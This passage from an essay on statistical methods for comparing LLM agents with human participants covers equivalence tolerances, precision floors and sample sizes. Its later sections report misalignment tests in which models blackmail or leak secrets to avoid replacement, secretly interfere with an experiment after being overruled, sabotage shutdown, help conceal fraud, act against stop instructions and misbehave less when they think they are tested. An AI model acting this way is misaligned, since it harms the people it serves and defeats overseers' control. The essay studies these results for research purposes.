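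That can happen because replacing one of 43 people barely affects the group. The same is true of averages. If an agent that always gives 20 tokens replaced a typical person in the invented study, the mean of the 24 players would rise by only 10/24, or about 0.4 tokens. Any agent would be within a tolerance of 2 tokens for the group's mean, so the tolerance has to shrink as the group grows.

The p-values in this study also need care, because He and colleagues repeatedly resampled the labelled items and counted each resample as a new observation when calculating the standard error. On the film ratings, the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples grew, even though the number of ratings stayed the same.

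Calderon and co-authors' test, which supplied ε, removes each person in turn and checks whether the LLM agrees with the remaining people about as well as that person did. Both methods need the same people to label all the items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, drop that requirement. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label and measures the change in agreement. For groups of three, the largest acceptable loss is

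0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The formula reduces the tolerance for larger groups in proportion to their size. Replacing a person with an agent is allowed to lower agreement by 0.01 if human agreement is 0.9, and by 0.08 if it is 0.2.

Omar and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 using simulated data, where they knew the correct labels. At that setting, with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of simulated LLMs that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They then used the same factor for all 20 of their real datasets. This is a good way to choose an otherwise arbitrary constant, provided the simulation resembles the real task.

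The formula still gives a looser tolerance when people agree less, whether they hold different views or aren't paying attention. In the simulations, an LLM that labelled at random sometimes passed, but only when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Neither of He and colleagues' datasets meets that standard, although the film ratings miss it by only 0.001.

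Both replacement tests that Calderon worked on are one-sided. They only require the LLM to be no worse than people, so it can't fail by agreeing with them too well. This suits someone who wants reliable labels. With the default prompt, LLMs passed the AltRA test in 71 cases, and in 49 of these the LLM raised the group's agreement. If the claim is that the LLM is similar to people, higher agreement is a warning sign, because the LLM may be hiding real disagreement among them. Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version for testing similarity, in which the LLM also fails if it raises agreement by more than the tolerance.

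### Several measures need several tolerances

A tolerance applies to one measure. Suppose the researcher in the invented study sets a tolerance of 2 tokens for the mean and 10 percentage points each for the share of players who give nothing and the share who give everything. The same 24 people and 500 runs then produce three different results, one for each measure.

| Measure | Agent minus people | 90% interval | Tolerance | Result |
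|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gift | 1 token | −1.6 to 3.6 | 2 tokens | Undecided |
| Share giving nothing | −30 points | −45 to −15 | 10 points | Too different |
| Share giving everything | −20 points | −35 to −5 | 10 points | Different, perhaps by less than the tolerance |

Twenty-four people are too few to settle whether the agent's mean is close enough to the human mean, but they are enough to show that some people free-ride and the agent does not. This difference is the clearest finding in the data, and a researcher who had set a tolerance only for the mean would have missed it.

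Two measures in the same unit can also need different tolerances. The means differ by 1 token, while the Wasserstein distance is 5 tokens. That distance can't be negative, so sampling noise pushes it up, and even two groups drawn from the same population will usually be some distance apart. Unlike the tolerance for a difference in means, the tolerance for the Wasserstein distance has to allow for this.

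Some claims of equivalence cover only one measure by design. Yang (2026) argues in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* that, under certain assumptions, an LLM can predict people's average responses about as well as possible, judged by squared error. Yang states that this does not establish whether the distributions of responses match. In the invented study, an agent that gave 10 tokens every time would be the best possible predictor by that measure, even though most of the people give nothing or everything.

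Real agents can also rank differently on different measures, so no single tolerance could describe how close the simulations in the following two studies are to people. Liu and colleagues scored LLMs separately on how well they reproduced the direction and the size of human effects. GPT-5 Nano had the best score of all on direction when its prompts included a detailed life story, and the best score on size when the prompts only told it to act as a participant. In Park and colleagues' study, adding the interview and survey answers roughly halved seven of eight distortions, such as too little variety in the simulated answers. The eighth, a tendency to choose more like a self-interested money-maximiser than people do, didn't improve.

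The researcher also has to decide how many measures an agent must pass. One study comparing AI-written questions with official ones required all 24 criteria to pass for "strict similarity" and at least 19 for "practical similarity". Only 9 to 12 passed, depending on the judge and the method of analysis, even though the AI-written questions had slightly higher overall averages. They mostly passed on accuracy and clear answer options, but failed to show equivalence on criteria such as difficulty and depth.

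Requiring an agent to pass every test can reject an agent that is similar. If such an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 24 independent tests, it will pass all of them only 8% of the time. Letting a researcher claim similarity after any single pass can produce false claims. An agent right at the edge of the tolerance on every measure, with a 5% chance of passing each of the 24 tests, has a 71% chance of passing at least one. Measures of the same behaviour are rarely independent, so the true figures would be less extreme.

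Before seeing how the agent compares with people, the researcher should record the measures, the tolerance for each and the reason for it, and how many measures must pass. A tolerance based on human variation should come from an earlier group of people, so that one unusual sample can't affect both the tolerance and the result. Park and colleagues registered their main analyses in advance and say that they added the eight distortion measures and the combined simulation later. Without a record made in advance, a researcher who has seen the interval from −1.6 to 3.6 could choose a tolerance of 4 tokens, find a respectable reason for it and report that the agent plays like people.

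## What a comparison with few people can show

An agent can play the public goods game thousands of times overnight at little cost, while every extra person takes time and money to recruit. A researcher with a small comparison group may hope that more agent runs will make up for it, but they hardly help. The error in the difference between the agent and the people comes from both sides:

standard error of the difference = √(people's standard error² + agent's standard error²)

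More runs reduce only the agent's part of the standard error of the difference. In the invented study, that standard error is 1.84 tokens after 10 runs, 1.59 after 500 and 1.58 after 10,000. More runs can never bring it below 1.58, which is the standard error of the people's mean.

The same limit applies to researchers who use an LLM's answers instead of people's. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a way to choose the number of simulated answers so that the resulting intervals reflect how far the LLM's answers differ from people's. For yes/no questions, that number also estimates how many people the LLM is worth. As a rough illustration, suppose an LLM's share of yes answers is off by 5 percentage points. A survey of 100 people typically has a sampling error of about that size when opinion is evenly split, so the LLM is worth about 100 people,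 however many answers it generates.

### The precision floor

An agent passes an equivalence test if the observed gap, ignoring its sign, plus 1.645 standard errors is smaller than the tolerance. The best possible case is an agent whose mean exactly equals the people's and which has played so often that its own error is negligible. Only the people's error then remains, so the tolerance has to be larger than

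1.645 × people's standard error

This is the formula for the precision floor, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) define in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* With 24 people it gives the 2.6 tokens mentioned earlier (1.645 × 1.58), so no independently run agent can pass with a tolerance of 2 tokens, even if it plays exactly as the whole population does.

The invented study therefore could not have shown similarity whatever the agent did, though a gap of more than about 2 + 2.6 = 4.6 tokens would have shown that the agent was too different.

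The number of people needed to bring the floor under 2 tokens is

(1.645 × 7.75 ÷ 2)² ≈ 40.6

or 41 people. But 41 are enough only if the observed gap is zero and the agent's own error is negligible. If the gap is 1 token, as in the invented study, only 1 token of the tolerance is left for sampling error. It then takes about 171 people, counting the small error from the agent's 500 runs.

Planning for even 171 people is not enough if the true gap is 1 token, because the observed gap will be larger than 1 token about half the time. The table gives an agent's chances of passing with 500 runs and a tolerance of 2 tokens.

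| People | Precision floor | Largest observed gap that passes | Chance of passing, true gap 0 | Chance of passing, true gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.6 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 41 | 1.99 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 63% | 34% |
| 171 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.6 | 1.3 | Over 99% | 79% |

(These figures use the normal approximation. With small samples, the researcher needs slightly more people.)

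Planning with the agent's variation instead of people's can make these numbers badly wrong. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that LLM answers usually vary much less than human ones, which makes a small sample look sufficient. The invented agent's standard deviation is 3 tokens. Using 3 instead of 7.75 in the formula above would suggest that 7 people are enough to bring the floor under 2.

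The researcher can get below the floor by building a persona from each participant and comparing each person with their own persona, so that some of the luck in who took part affects both sides equally. If the differences between people's gifts and their personas' gifts had a standard deviation of 3 tokens, the standard error of the average difference would be 3/√24 ≈ 0.6 tokens and the floor would be about 1 token. This works only if the personas predict individuals well. When Shao and colleagues built personas from thousands of survey respondents, the intervals for the difference were about as wide as the people's sampling error alone would have made them.

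Large samples cause a different problem with an ordinary significance test. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports that when the data from many experiments were combined, every LLM differed significantly from people (p < 0.001). With that much data, the test detected even small deviations, and it couldn't show which LLM was closest to people.

### A dummy that predicts no effect

Even with enough people, passing an equivalence test can be weak evidence when the claim is about an effect, meaning how much a change in the task alters behaviour.

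Suppose 333 people play the public goods game as usual, and another 333 first read a message that most players give generously. The people who read the message give 0.5 tokens more, with a standard error of 0.6. The researcher wants to know whether the message changes the agent's gifts by about as much, within 2 tokens. Now take a dummy that always predicts an effect of zero. It passes because

0.5 + 1.645 × 0.6 ≈ 1.5 tokens

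is less than 2. An agent that ignored the message completely could pass in the same way.

Shao and colleagues call this dummy the zero reference. In this example, no independent agent can pass with a tolerance below the floor of about 1 token, and the dummy also passes with any tolerance above 1.5 tokens. A pass can therefore distinguish an agent that responds to the message from the dummy, which doesn't, only if the tolerance is between 1 and 1.5 tokens. That range is as wide as the human effect, so it is very narrow when the effect is small.

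Shao and colleagues applied this check to data from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). That study collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants in total. Its researchers had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to each version of a survey. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.81 with the real ones across 156 contrasts (comparisons between two versions) for which the experiments' original researchers had predicted a result.

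With a tolerance of 0.20 human standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 contrasts. The dummy passed on 72.

| | Dummy passes | Dummy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 | 98 |
| Total | 72 | 84 | 156 |

GPT-4's 58 passes are therefore no evidence that it can predict how people respond, because a simulation with no real response, but as much random noise as GPT-4's predictions, would have passed about 61 times. But GPT-4 passed 16 contrasts that the dummy failed. The same simulation would have done this only 1.58 times on average, so GPT-4 did predict some real effects.

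Another common score is how often model and human results match on whether an effect is statistically significant. The dummy matched the human results on 93 of the 156 contrasts because most of the human effects were not significant. GPT-4 matched them on 91 or 110, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated the error in its predictions.

A single pass where the dummy fails can also be luck. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, the human effect is 0.118 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.05. The dummy passes only at a tolerance of just over 0.200, so it narrowly fails at 0.20. A simulation with no real response would pass 43% of the time, because a little noise in the right direction is enough. The 16 passes are convincing because they are ten times as many as chance would produce.

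Shao and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. They added it after seeing the results of another part of their study, and they chose the tolerance of 0.20 for data that already existed. GPT-4 is also an old model. But researchers can do the check before they run an agent, because it doesn't require a model.

### How many people an effect takes

Measuring an effect takes more people than measuring an average because both groups contribute sampling error. If the groups are the same size and the tolerance is in standard deviations, the floor falls below the tolerance when each group has more than

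2 × (1.645 ÷ tolerance)²

people. That is about 136 per group for a tolerance of 0.20 and about 540 for 0.10. Halving the tolerance always requires four times as many people. In the 70 experiments, a tolerance of 0.10 would have been at or below the floor for 63% of the contrasts, so no independent prediction could have passed on them.

Shao and colleagues also tested newer models on two experiments with enough people for a tolerance of 0.10. One experiment had 4,003 American participants, some of whom learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. This hardly changed what participants said they would do about it. The effect was 0.007 standard deviations for people and 0.028 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so Sonnet passed. But the dummy also passes here with any tolerance above 0.053. Two smaller models passed too, although the message slightly reduced their stated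 intentions.

On another question in the same experiment, the message had a much larger effect on people. It changed their beliefs about what other Americans think by 0.351 standard deviations, but changed Sonnet's answers by only 0.065. Sonnet did respond in the right direction, since personas that had underestimated other people's support by more tended to raise their estimates by more. Sonnet's pass on intentions showed only that the message had little effect on the intentions of either people or Sonnet, not that Sonnet responds to such messages as people do.

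Their last example is a group experiment. Teams of five people had to share facts to find the best option. Shao and colleagues looked at two of its conditions, one with an LLM leading the discussion and one with no leader, each with 70 teams. The teams with an LLM leader mentioned 2.9 more facts on average, out of 30. The standard error was 0.81, so the precision floor was

1.645 × 0.81 ≈ 1.33 facts

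or almost half of the effect. To reach a floor of 1 fact, the researchers would have needed about 125 teams in each of these conditions, or 1,250 people across the two.

When Sonnet played all five members of each team, the LLM leader added 1.02 facts. Sonnet would have passed only with a tolerance of more than 3.28 facts, which is larger than the human effect. Sonnet also had little room to match people, because its teams mentioned an average of 27.24 out of 30 facts without a leader, so a leader could have added at most 2.76.

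### What counts as one observation

The group experiment involved 350 people in each condition, but the calculation above uses 70 because people in the same team influence one another. Counting every person, or every move, as a separate observation makes the standard error too small, a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication.

Suppose the 24 people in the invented study each play ten rounds, with new partners every time. That produces 240 moves. Treating them as 240 independent observations gives a standard error of 7.75/√240 = 0.5 tokens. This is right only if two moves by the same person are no more alike than moves by two strangers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of LLMs' cultural values, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

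1 + correlation × (moves per person − 1)

The correlation measures how alike one person's moves are. Dividing the number of moves by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

| Correlation between one person's moves | Design effect | What 240 moves are worth | Precision floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 240 | 0.8 tokens |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 44 | 1.9 tokens |
| 1 | 10 | 24 | 2.6 tokens |

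If each person made the same choice in every round, nine extra rounds would add no information. If the correlation between a person's choices were 0.5, the first few extra rounds would add some, but even a thousand rounds per person would give no more information than 48 independent observations.

Fixed groups make this worse. If the 24 people play in six groups of four that stay together, each person soon responds to what the other three did. In the extreme case where all four members of each group end up giving the same amount, the study has only six independent results. If those six vary as much as individual gifts do, the floor is 5.2 tokens.

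The same correction applies to the AI race experiment described earlier, where each LLM's 60 records came from 30 races against a copy of itself. If the two records from a race have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1.8, and the 60 records carry about as much information as 33 independent ones.

The simplest remedy is to average all the moves of each person, or of each group that plays together, and analyse those averages. Lin points out that this gives the same result as a more complicated statistical model when everyone supplies the same number of observations. Averaging discards the pattern of play from round to round, so testing a claim about how people respond to each other's moves requires the more complicated model.

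### Runs, prompts and models

Many runs of one model don't amount to many participants, though *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that answers to the same prompt in separate sessions may be independent draws from that model.

*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) compared 199 students with what it calls an AI sample of 60 independent runs of GPT-4. Each condition had 15 runs, which the researchers considered enough because the output varied so little. That argument is reasonable for a claim about GPT-4 with those prompts, but it doesn't support a claim about LLMs in general, because the sample contains only one LLM.

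Suppose a researcher runs five models 500 times each, and their average gifts are 4, 8, 11, 14 and 18 tokens. The standard error of the overall average is about 0.1 tokens if the 2,500 runs are treated as independent, and 2.4 if the five models are treated as the sample. The larger figure is the right one for a claim about LLMs in general, but it still assumes the five are a fair sample of all LLMs, which is doubtful when several come from the same developer.

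Corrections for this kind of data also become unreliable when there are few models. According to *GYROval*, comparisons of 11 to 20 models may give false positives 8% to 12% of the time when the intended rate is 5%. When there are fewer than five models, Lin recommends only describing their results.

Prompts can be the unit too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in LLMs, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. Counting every answer separately would have made the sample for one of its measurements look more than a hundred times larger. In the invented study, the agent's 500 runs all use the same instructions, so they don't show whether it would still give 11 tokens if the rules were worded differently.

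### Stopping when the results settle down

Small human samples are common. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants in user studies at the CHI conference. With 20 people, the floor for an average is 0.37 standard deviations, or almost 3 tokens in the invented study.

Researchers also rarely explain how they chose the number of people. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed papers that used people to evaluate computer-generated text. None of the papers had used a power analysis, a calculation of how many observations a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

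In their study of how consistently persona agents and people answer questions, Kim and colleagues set out to recruit people until the human scores stabilised. They recruited in five waves, which brought the total to 20, 30, 41, 53 and then 63 people. After each later wave, they used a significance test to compare everyone recruited so far with everyone recruited before that wave. No comparison was significant, so they concluded that the human baseline was stable.

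The last test compared 63 people with 53 of those same 63, so it could hardly have found a problem. To produce a significant difference, the ten new people would have had to average about 2.8 standard deviations away from the others. On the score for repeating earlier answers, the first 53 averaged 0.95, so the ten new people would have had to average about 0.75. Comparing the ten directly with the 53 would have detected a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

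Kim and colleagues used snowball recruitment, so later participants probably resembled earlier ones, which might also explain why the waves agreed. The scores could have settled at a value typical of this social network but not of people in general. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method limits how representative the sample is.

Still, 63 people were probably enough for the main result. The standard deviation of people's internal consistency score was 0.05, so the precision floor was

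1.645 × 0.05 ÷ √63 ≈ 0.01

People averaged 0.90 on this score and the best group of agents averaged 0.81, a gap about nine times the floor. Even the first 20 people would have been enough to detect it. If the recruitment chains reduced the 63 people to the equivalent of 30 independent people, the floor would still be only 0.015.

For some of the other comparisons, Kim and colleagues had too few agents, with only ten personas in each group. One group averaged 0.93 on repeating earlier answers and people averaged 0.94, but the 90% interval for that difference extends about 0.06 in each direction, almost entirely because there were so few personas. Testing more would have narrowed the interval and cost about a dollar per persona.

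A better stopping rule would set the required precision in advance. The researcher in the invented study could decide to recruit until the standard error of the people's mean falls below 0.6 tokens, which would put the floor just under 1. This rule doesn't depend on whether the agent looks human, so the researcher wouldn't be tempted to stop when the result is convenient.

### A vote among fifteen players

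Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, asked 15 people which of three computer opponents in a combat game was the most human-like. An LLM directed the first opponent by choosing among skills learned in training. The second followed hand-written rules, and the third was a single program trained by trial and error. Nine people chose the opponent directed by the LLM, five chose the trained program and one chose the opponent that followed hand-written rules.

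The researchers report that this differs significantly from an even split, with p = 0.027. The published counts give a different figure. An even split would be five votes each, so the standard test gives

((9 − 5)² + (5 − 5)² + (1 − 5)²) ÷ 5 = 6.4

which corresponds to p = 0.041. An exact calculation, which adds up the probabilities of all results at least this uneven, gives 0.043. That is still below 0.05, but the result depends on a single voter. If one of the nine had chosen the trained program instead, p would have been about 0.07.

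The test also doesn't show that the LLM's team looked more human than the trained program. Among the 14 people who chose one of those two, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would happen 42% of the time if people were equally likely to choose either. The clearest finding is that few people chose the hand-written rules.

The exact 95% interval for nine votes out of 15 runs from 32% to 84%. The LLM's team could therefore be the first choice of most players or of about a third, the share that random voting would produce.

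None of this shows that the LLM's team seemed human. The players didn't rate any human opponents, and even the LLM's team averaged 2.8 out of 5 for human-likeness, slightly below neutral. Hösch and colleagues describe their sample as modest.

The researchers had far more data for matches between the computer teams, but drew too strong a conclusion from it. In 1,000 games, the hand-written rules won 51.5% and the LLM's team won 46.4%. They call the two statistically equivalent because p was 0.103, but they didn't set a limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 10 percentage points, so the teams would pass an equivalence test only if that limit were slightly more than 10 points.

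### What a small sample can support

A small sample can reveal a large difference, such as the one in free-riding between the agent and the 24 people in the invented study. If 7 of the 24 people gave nothing, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of people who free-ride is 13% to 51%, while the agent's interval ends at 0.7%. At that rate of 7 in 24, a sample of eight people would have a 94% chance of including at least one free-rider.

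Showing that people never do something is much harder. If none of the 24 had given all 20 tokens, as many as 12% of the population might still do so. When an agent makes a move that no one in a small comparison group made, researchers should be slow to call it inhuman.

A small group can also be enough when its members perform very similarly. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared nine LLMs with people at working out what two computer programs did without seeing their source code. They scored each answer out of seven. For each program, they selected the ten people with the most points per minute from the 48 who had done the tasks, then used one side of an equivalence test to check whether an LLM's score was less than one point below theirs.

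The ten people's standard deviation was 0.5 points on one program and 0.7 on the other, so the floors were about 0.3 and 0.4 points. A tolerance of one point was therefore realistic. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs, with five runs each.

The group varied so little partly because the researchers had picked the best performers. On the first program, the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for all 48 people, so ten people chosen at random would have had a floor of almost one point. The researchers also chose the ten by their results on the same task, so the formula doesn't show how well they would do on a different one. The study supports the claim that three LLMs came close to the best people on these two programs, but two programs are too few for a general claim about this kind of work.

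More runs would have helped when Doria and colleagues compared three leading commercial models, as a group, with people. On the first program, the models averaged 1.5 points less than the people, and the data could not rule out a shortfall of up to 2.2 points. About 80% of the variance came from the models, mainly because Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores varied widely between runs. A researcher should work out which side contributes more error before deciding whether to add people or runs.

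Exact tests are useful with so few observations because they don't rely on approximations that need large samples. Doria and colleagues used one to compare five runs of a model under normal conditions with five runs in which it received a program's full code at once. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, so the lowest possible p is 2/252, or about 0.008, which occurs when every score in one group is higher than every score in the other.

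That limit matters when researchers run many tests. Doria and colleagues made 90 such comparisons and corrected for the number of tests. Fifteen comparisons reached the lowest possible p-value, which the correction raised to 0.048. If only 14 had reached it, the corrected value would have been 0.051 and none would have counted as significant. With a few more runs per condition, the results would not have been so close to the significance threshold.

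A researcher who can't recruit more people may be able to add published data. Combining the 24 people with 150 from an earlier study of the same game would reduce the floor from 2.6 tokens to just under 1. The rules, stakes and instructions have to match closely, and the people have to come from the same target population. A researcher who reweights the combined sample has to calculate the floor from the effective sample size, which is smaller than the number of people.

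Data from several studies can also be better than the same amount from one. Suppose average gifts vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 1 token, even when the rules are identical. One session with 200 people has a floor of about 1.9 tokens for a claim about people in general, and adding participants to that session could not bring it below 1.6. Four sessions with 50 people each have a floor of about 1.2 tokens.

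## Judging an agent's conduct by what people do

Three in ten people in the invented study give nothing, while the agent always gives something. This difference is evidence against the claim that the agent behaves like people, but evidence for the claim that it behaves well. When an agent does something bad in a test, such as lying or cheating, the researcher has to decide whether it matters that people would have done it too.

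In a well-known test from 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Fortune (2025) gives blackmail rates from 79% for DeepSeek-R1 to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rates alone don't show how many people in the same position would have resorted to blackmail. Those models are also out of date, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the same test.

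### The case for a human control group

Running people through a test can show that the test is faulty. Summerfield and colleagues point out that some scenarios give a model conflicting instructions, such as to answer as many questions as possible and to shut down. Researchers then describe its wavering as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest checking whether a model also wavers when the same conflict appears in a harmless story, such as one about which dessert to recommend.

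The dessert version would show whether the menacing story matters, and giving people the original instructions would show whether those instructions are clear. If a third of those people also kept working, the researcher should rewrite the instructions before drawing conclusions about the agent. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions in general and don't mention human ones, but their argument supports both of these controls.

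Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) give a real example of this problem in *Position*, which reviews research that describes AI failures in human terms. One team reported that models sabotaged their own shutdown even when told to allow it. Later investigators traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also cite a survey of benchmarks in which 8 of 9 safety benchmarks had no human baseline. Yet their twelve recommendations do not include putting people through the scenario.

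People and agents have to be scored in the same way for a comparison between them to be valid. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of model answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the AI judge and the threshold for misalignment. If people and agents were scored with different judges and thresholds, a gap of nine points could come entirely from the scoring.

### Replies from researchers who run the tests

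Some tests aim only to show that a behaviour is possible. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the point of such tests is to show that a capability exists and what brings it out, rather than how the model usually behaves. The rate at which people do the same thing adds little to that claim, but it matters once someone quotes the model's rate as a sign of its character.

The way researchers find these scenarios can also make a human comparison unfair. Lynch and colleagues searched simulated workplaces for failures, then ran each chosen scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, an AI company overrules its agent's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of those runs. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these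 rates, because a low rate may only mean they didn't find the version of the scenario that would make that model fail.

Suppose an agent and people both misbehave 10% of the time in each of 50 scenarios. A researcher runs the agent 20 times in each scenario and keeps the one with the most misconduct. By luck alone, there is an 89% chance that the agent misbehaved in at least a quarter of its runs in that scenario. If 20 people went through only that scenario, about two would misbehave, so the agent would look much worse than they do. Running the agent again would remove the effect of luck, but if the scenario was tailored to the agent's weaknesses, the comparison would still be biased against the agent, because nobody tailored the scenario to people's weaknesses.

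A large enough gap between people and models could still be meaningful despite this objection. If 20 human researchers went through the overruled-objection scenario and none of them secretly interfered, the true human rate could still be as high as 14%, which is well below Gemini's 55%. A human baseline would be more informative about open interference. Many of the models put the experiment on hold without permission and told the team, and a conscientious employee might do the same.

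People in a laboratory also know that they are in an experiment, and such knowledge seems to affect models' behaviour a great deal. According to a summary that thezvi quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Claude blackmailed in 55% of cases when it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. People who know that no real executive will suffer are probably closer to the second condition.

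Another reply is that human behaviour doesn't excuse an agent's. Many people might blackmail someone to save their own life, and others might forgive them, because people have good reason to want to survive. But a developer may not want an agent to act on self-preservation at all, in which case a high rate of blackmail among people wouldn't make the agent's blackmail acceptable. The law also doesn't judge an extortionist by how often other people commit extortion. A Lawfare article argues that if a human extortionist had written the reasoning GPT-4.5 produced before its blackmail email, any court would call it intent.

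I think this reply is right about blackmail, but the human control is still useful. If the human rate were high, the developer would learn that the scenario puts strong pressure on anyone in it, and that replacing the agent with a person would not remove the danger.

Recruiting people also takes time. Summerfield and colleagues accept that some controls may not be worth the delay when models improve every few months. Gupta and colleagues discuss a related worry, that demands for more evidence have delayed action before, as with tobacco. They answer that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further tests if nobody presents it as settled.

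### What people do when they can cheat

Few researchers have given people the misconduct tests they give agents. The AI race experiment described earlier comes close, but choosing Unsafe was a legitimate move in that game. The clearest example is the two cheating experiments by Köbis and colleagues described at the start, in which LLMs carried out far more of the dishonest instructions than people did. In the die task, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the fully dishonest instructions, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98%.

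People might have worded their requests differently for a machine than for a person, so Köbis and colleagues also gave the LLMs instructions written for people, and people instructions written for LLMs. The gap remained. They then added warnings to the LLMs' prompts. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message worked best, while general reminders about honesty were less effective.

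There is far more data on people alone. In the standard experiment, a person rolls a die in private and earns more for reporting a higher number. The researcher can't catch any individual, but honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a higher average reveals cheating in the group. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind in *Preferences for truth-telling* and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each roll pays its face value, that corresponds to an average report of

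3.5 + 0.25 × (6 − 3.5) ≈ 4.1

This average is an ambiguous baseline for agents because it could come from a quarter of people always reporting a six or from nearly everyone exaggerating a little.

The human baseline also depends heavily on how people report. In two experiments, Köbis and colleagues had some people report ten die rolls themselves and others delegate the reporting to a machine. The payment was the same in every case.

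| How people reported the rolls | Share who chose full honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The share who chose to cheat ranged from 5% to 85%. People were much more willing to cheat when they didn't have to spell out the dishonest step.

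Agent tests usually differ from the die task in larger ways. A person who lies about a die gains a few cents from a research budget, while an agent that falsifies a company's records doesn't get paid, may harm a client and often leaves a log of what it did. A pooled rate from die-roll studies is a poor baseline for a fraud test. The researcher needs people who have faced the same test.

### A wargame with experts

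Bad conduct can be harder to define in a military crisis, where both attacking and backing down can lead to disaster. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with LLMs in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the LLMs simulated whole teams. The LLMs' choices broadly agreed with the experts', but the LLMs could be more aggressive and differed on individual actions. Telling an LLM that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

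In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played simulated nuclear crises against one another, and at least one player used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. But no people played the game, so the result doesn't show whether human experts would have been more restrained. The rules may have rewarded nuclear use.

The right comparison depends on the agent's purpose. An agent that stands in for a foreign government in a training exercise should escalate about as often as that government would, so being too peaceful is a fault. For an agent that advises a real commander, the main worry may be that it escalates more than experts do.

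### Testing in one direction

When only worse conduct matters, a one-sided test fits better than a test of sameness. Statisticians call it a non-inferiority test. The agent passes if

agent's misconduct rate − people's misconduct rate + 1.645 × standard error

is less than the tolerance. This is one half of the equivalence test. In the invented study, where the 90% interval for the difference in free-riding ran from −45 to −15 percentage points, the agent failed the equivalence test but passes this one even with a tolerance of zero.

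The one-sided test still needs enough people. Suppose the players also tell the group how much they gave. Three of the 24 people exaggerate (12.5%), and the agent exaggerates in 50 of its 500 runs (10%). The agent looks slightly more honest, but the upper end of the interval for the difference, agent minus people, is about 9 points, so the agent fails with a tolerance of 5 points. If 30 of 240 people had exaggerated, the upper end would be below 2 points and the agent would pass.

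A researcher who wants agents to behave better than people can set a negative tolerance. With a tolerance of −5 points, the agent has to be at least 5 points more honest than people.

An agent can also pass a one-sided test by doing nothing, so the researcher needs a separate test of whether it does its job. Reducing one kind of misconduct can also increase another. In a fraud scenario that Lynch and colleagues ran, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In another run, it leaked his files to a lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop acting. Lynch and colleagues count both as failures. An agent trained only to avoid helping with fraud might leak files and warn investors against instructions more often.

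### Driving as the most developed case

Automated driving has some of the best human baselines, because police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades. But comparing crashes per mile can mislead if automated cars drive on different roads from human drivers. The table gives an invented example, with crashes per million miles.

| | City streets | Motorways | Share of miles in the city | All roads |
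|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Automated cars | 3 | 0.8 | 90% | 2.8 |
| People, reweighted to the cars' roads | 4 | 1 | 90% | 3.7 |

The automated cars are safer on both kinds of road but look worse overall because they do most of their driving in the city, where crashes are more common. On the same mix of roads, they have about 25% fewer crashes than people. An agent that receives mostly difficult tasks also needs to be compared with people on the same mix of tasks.

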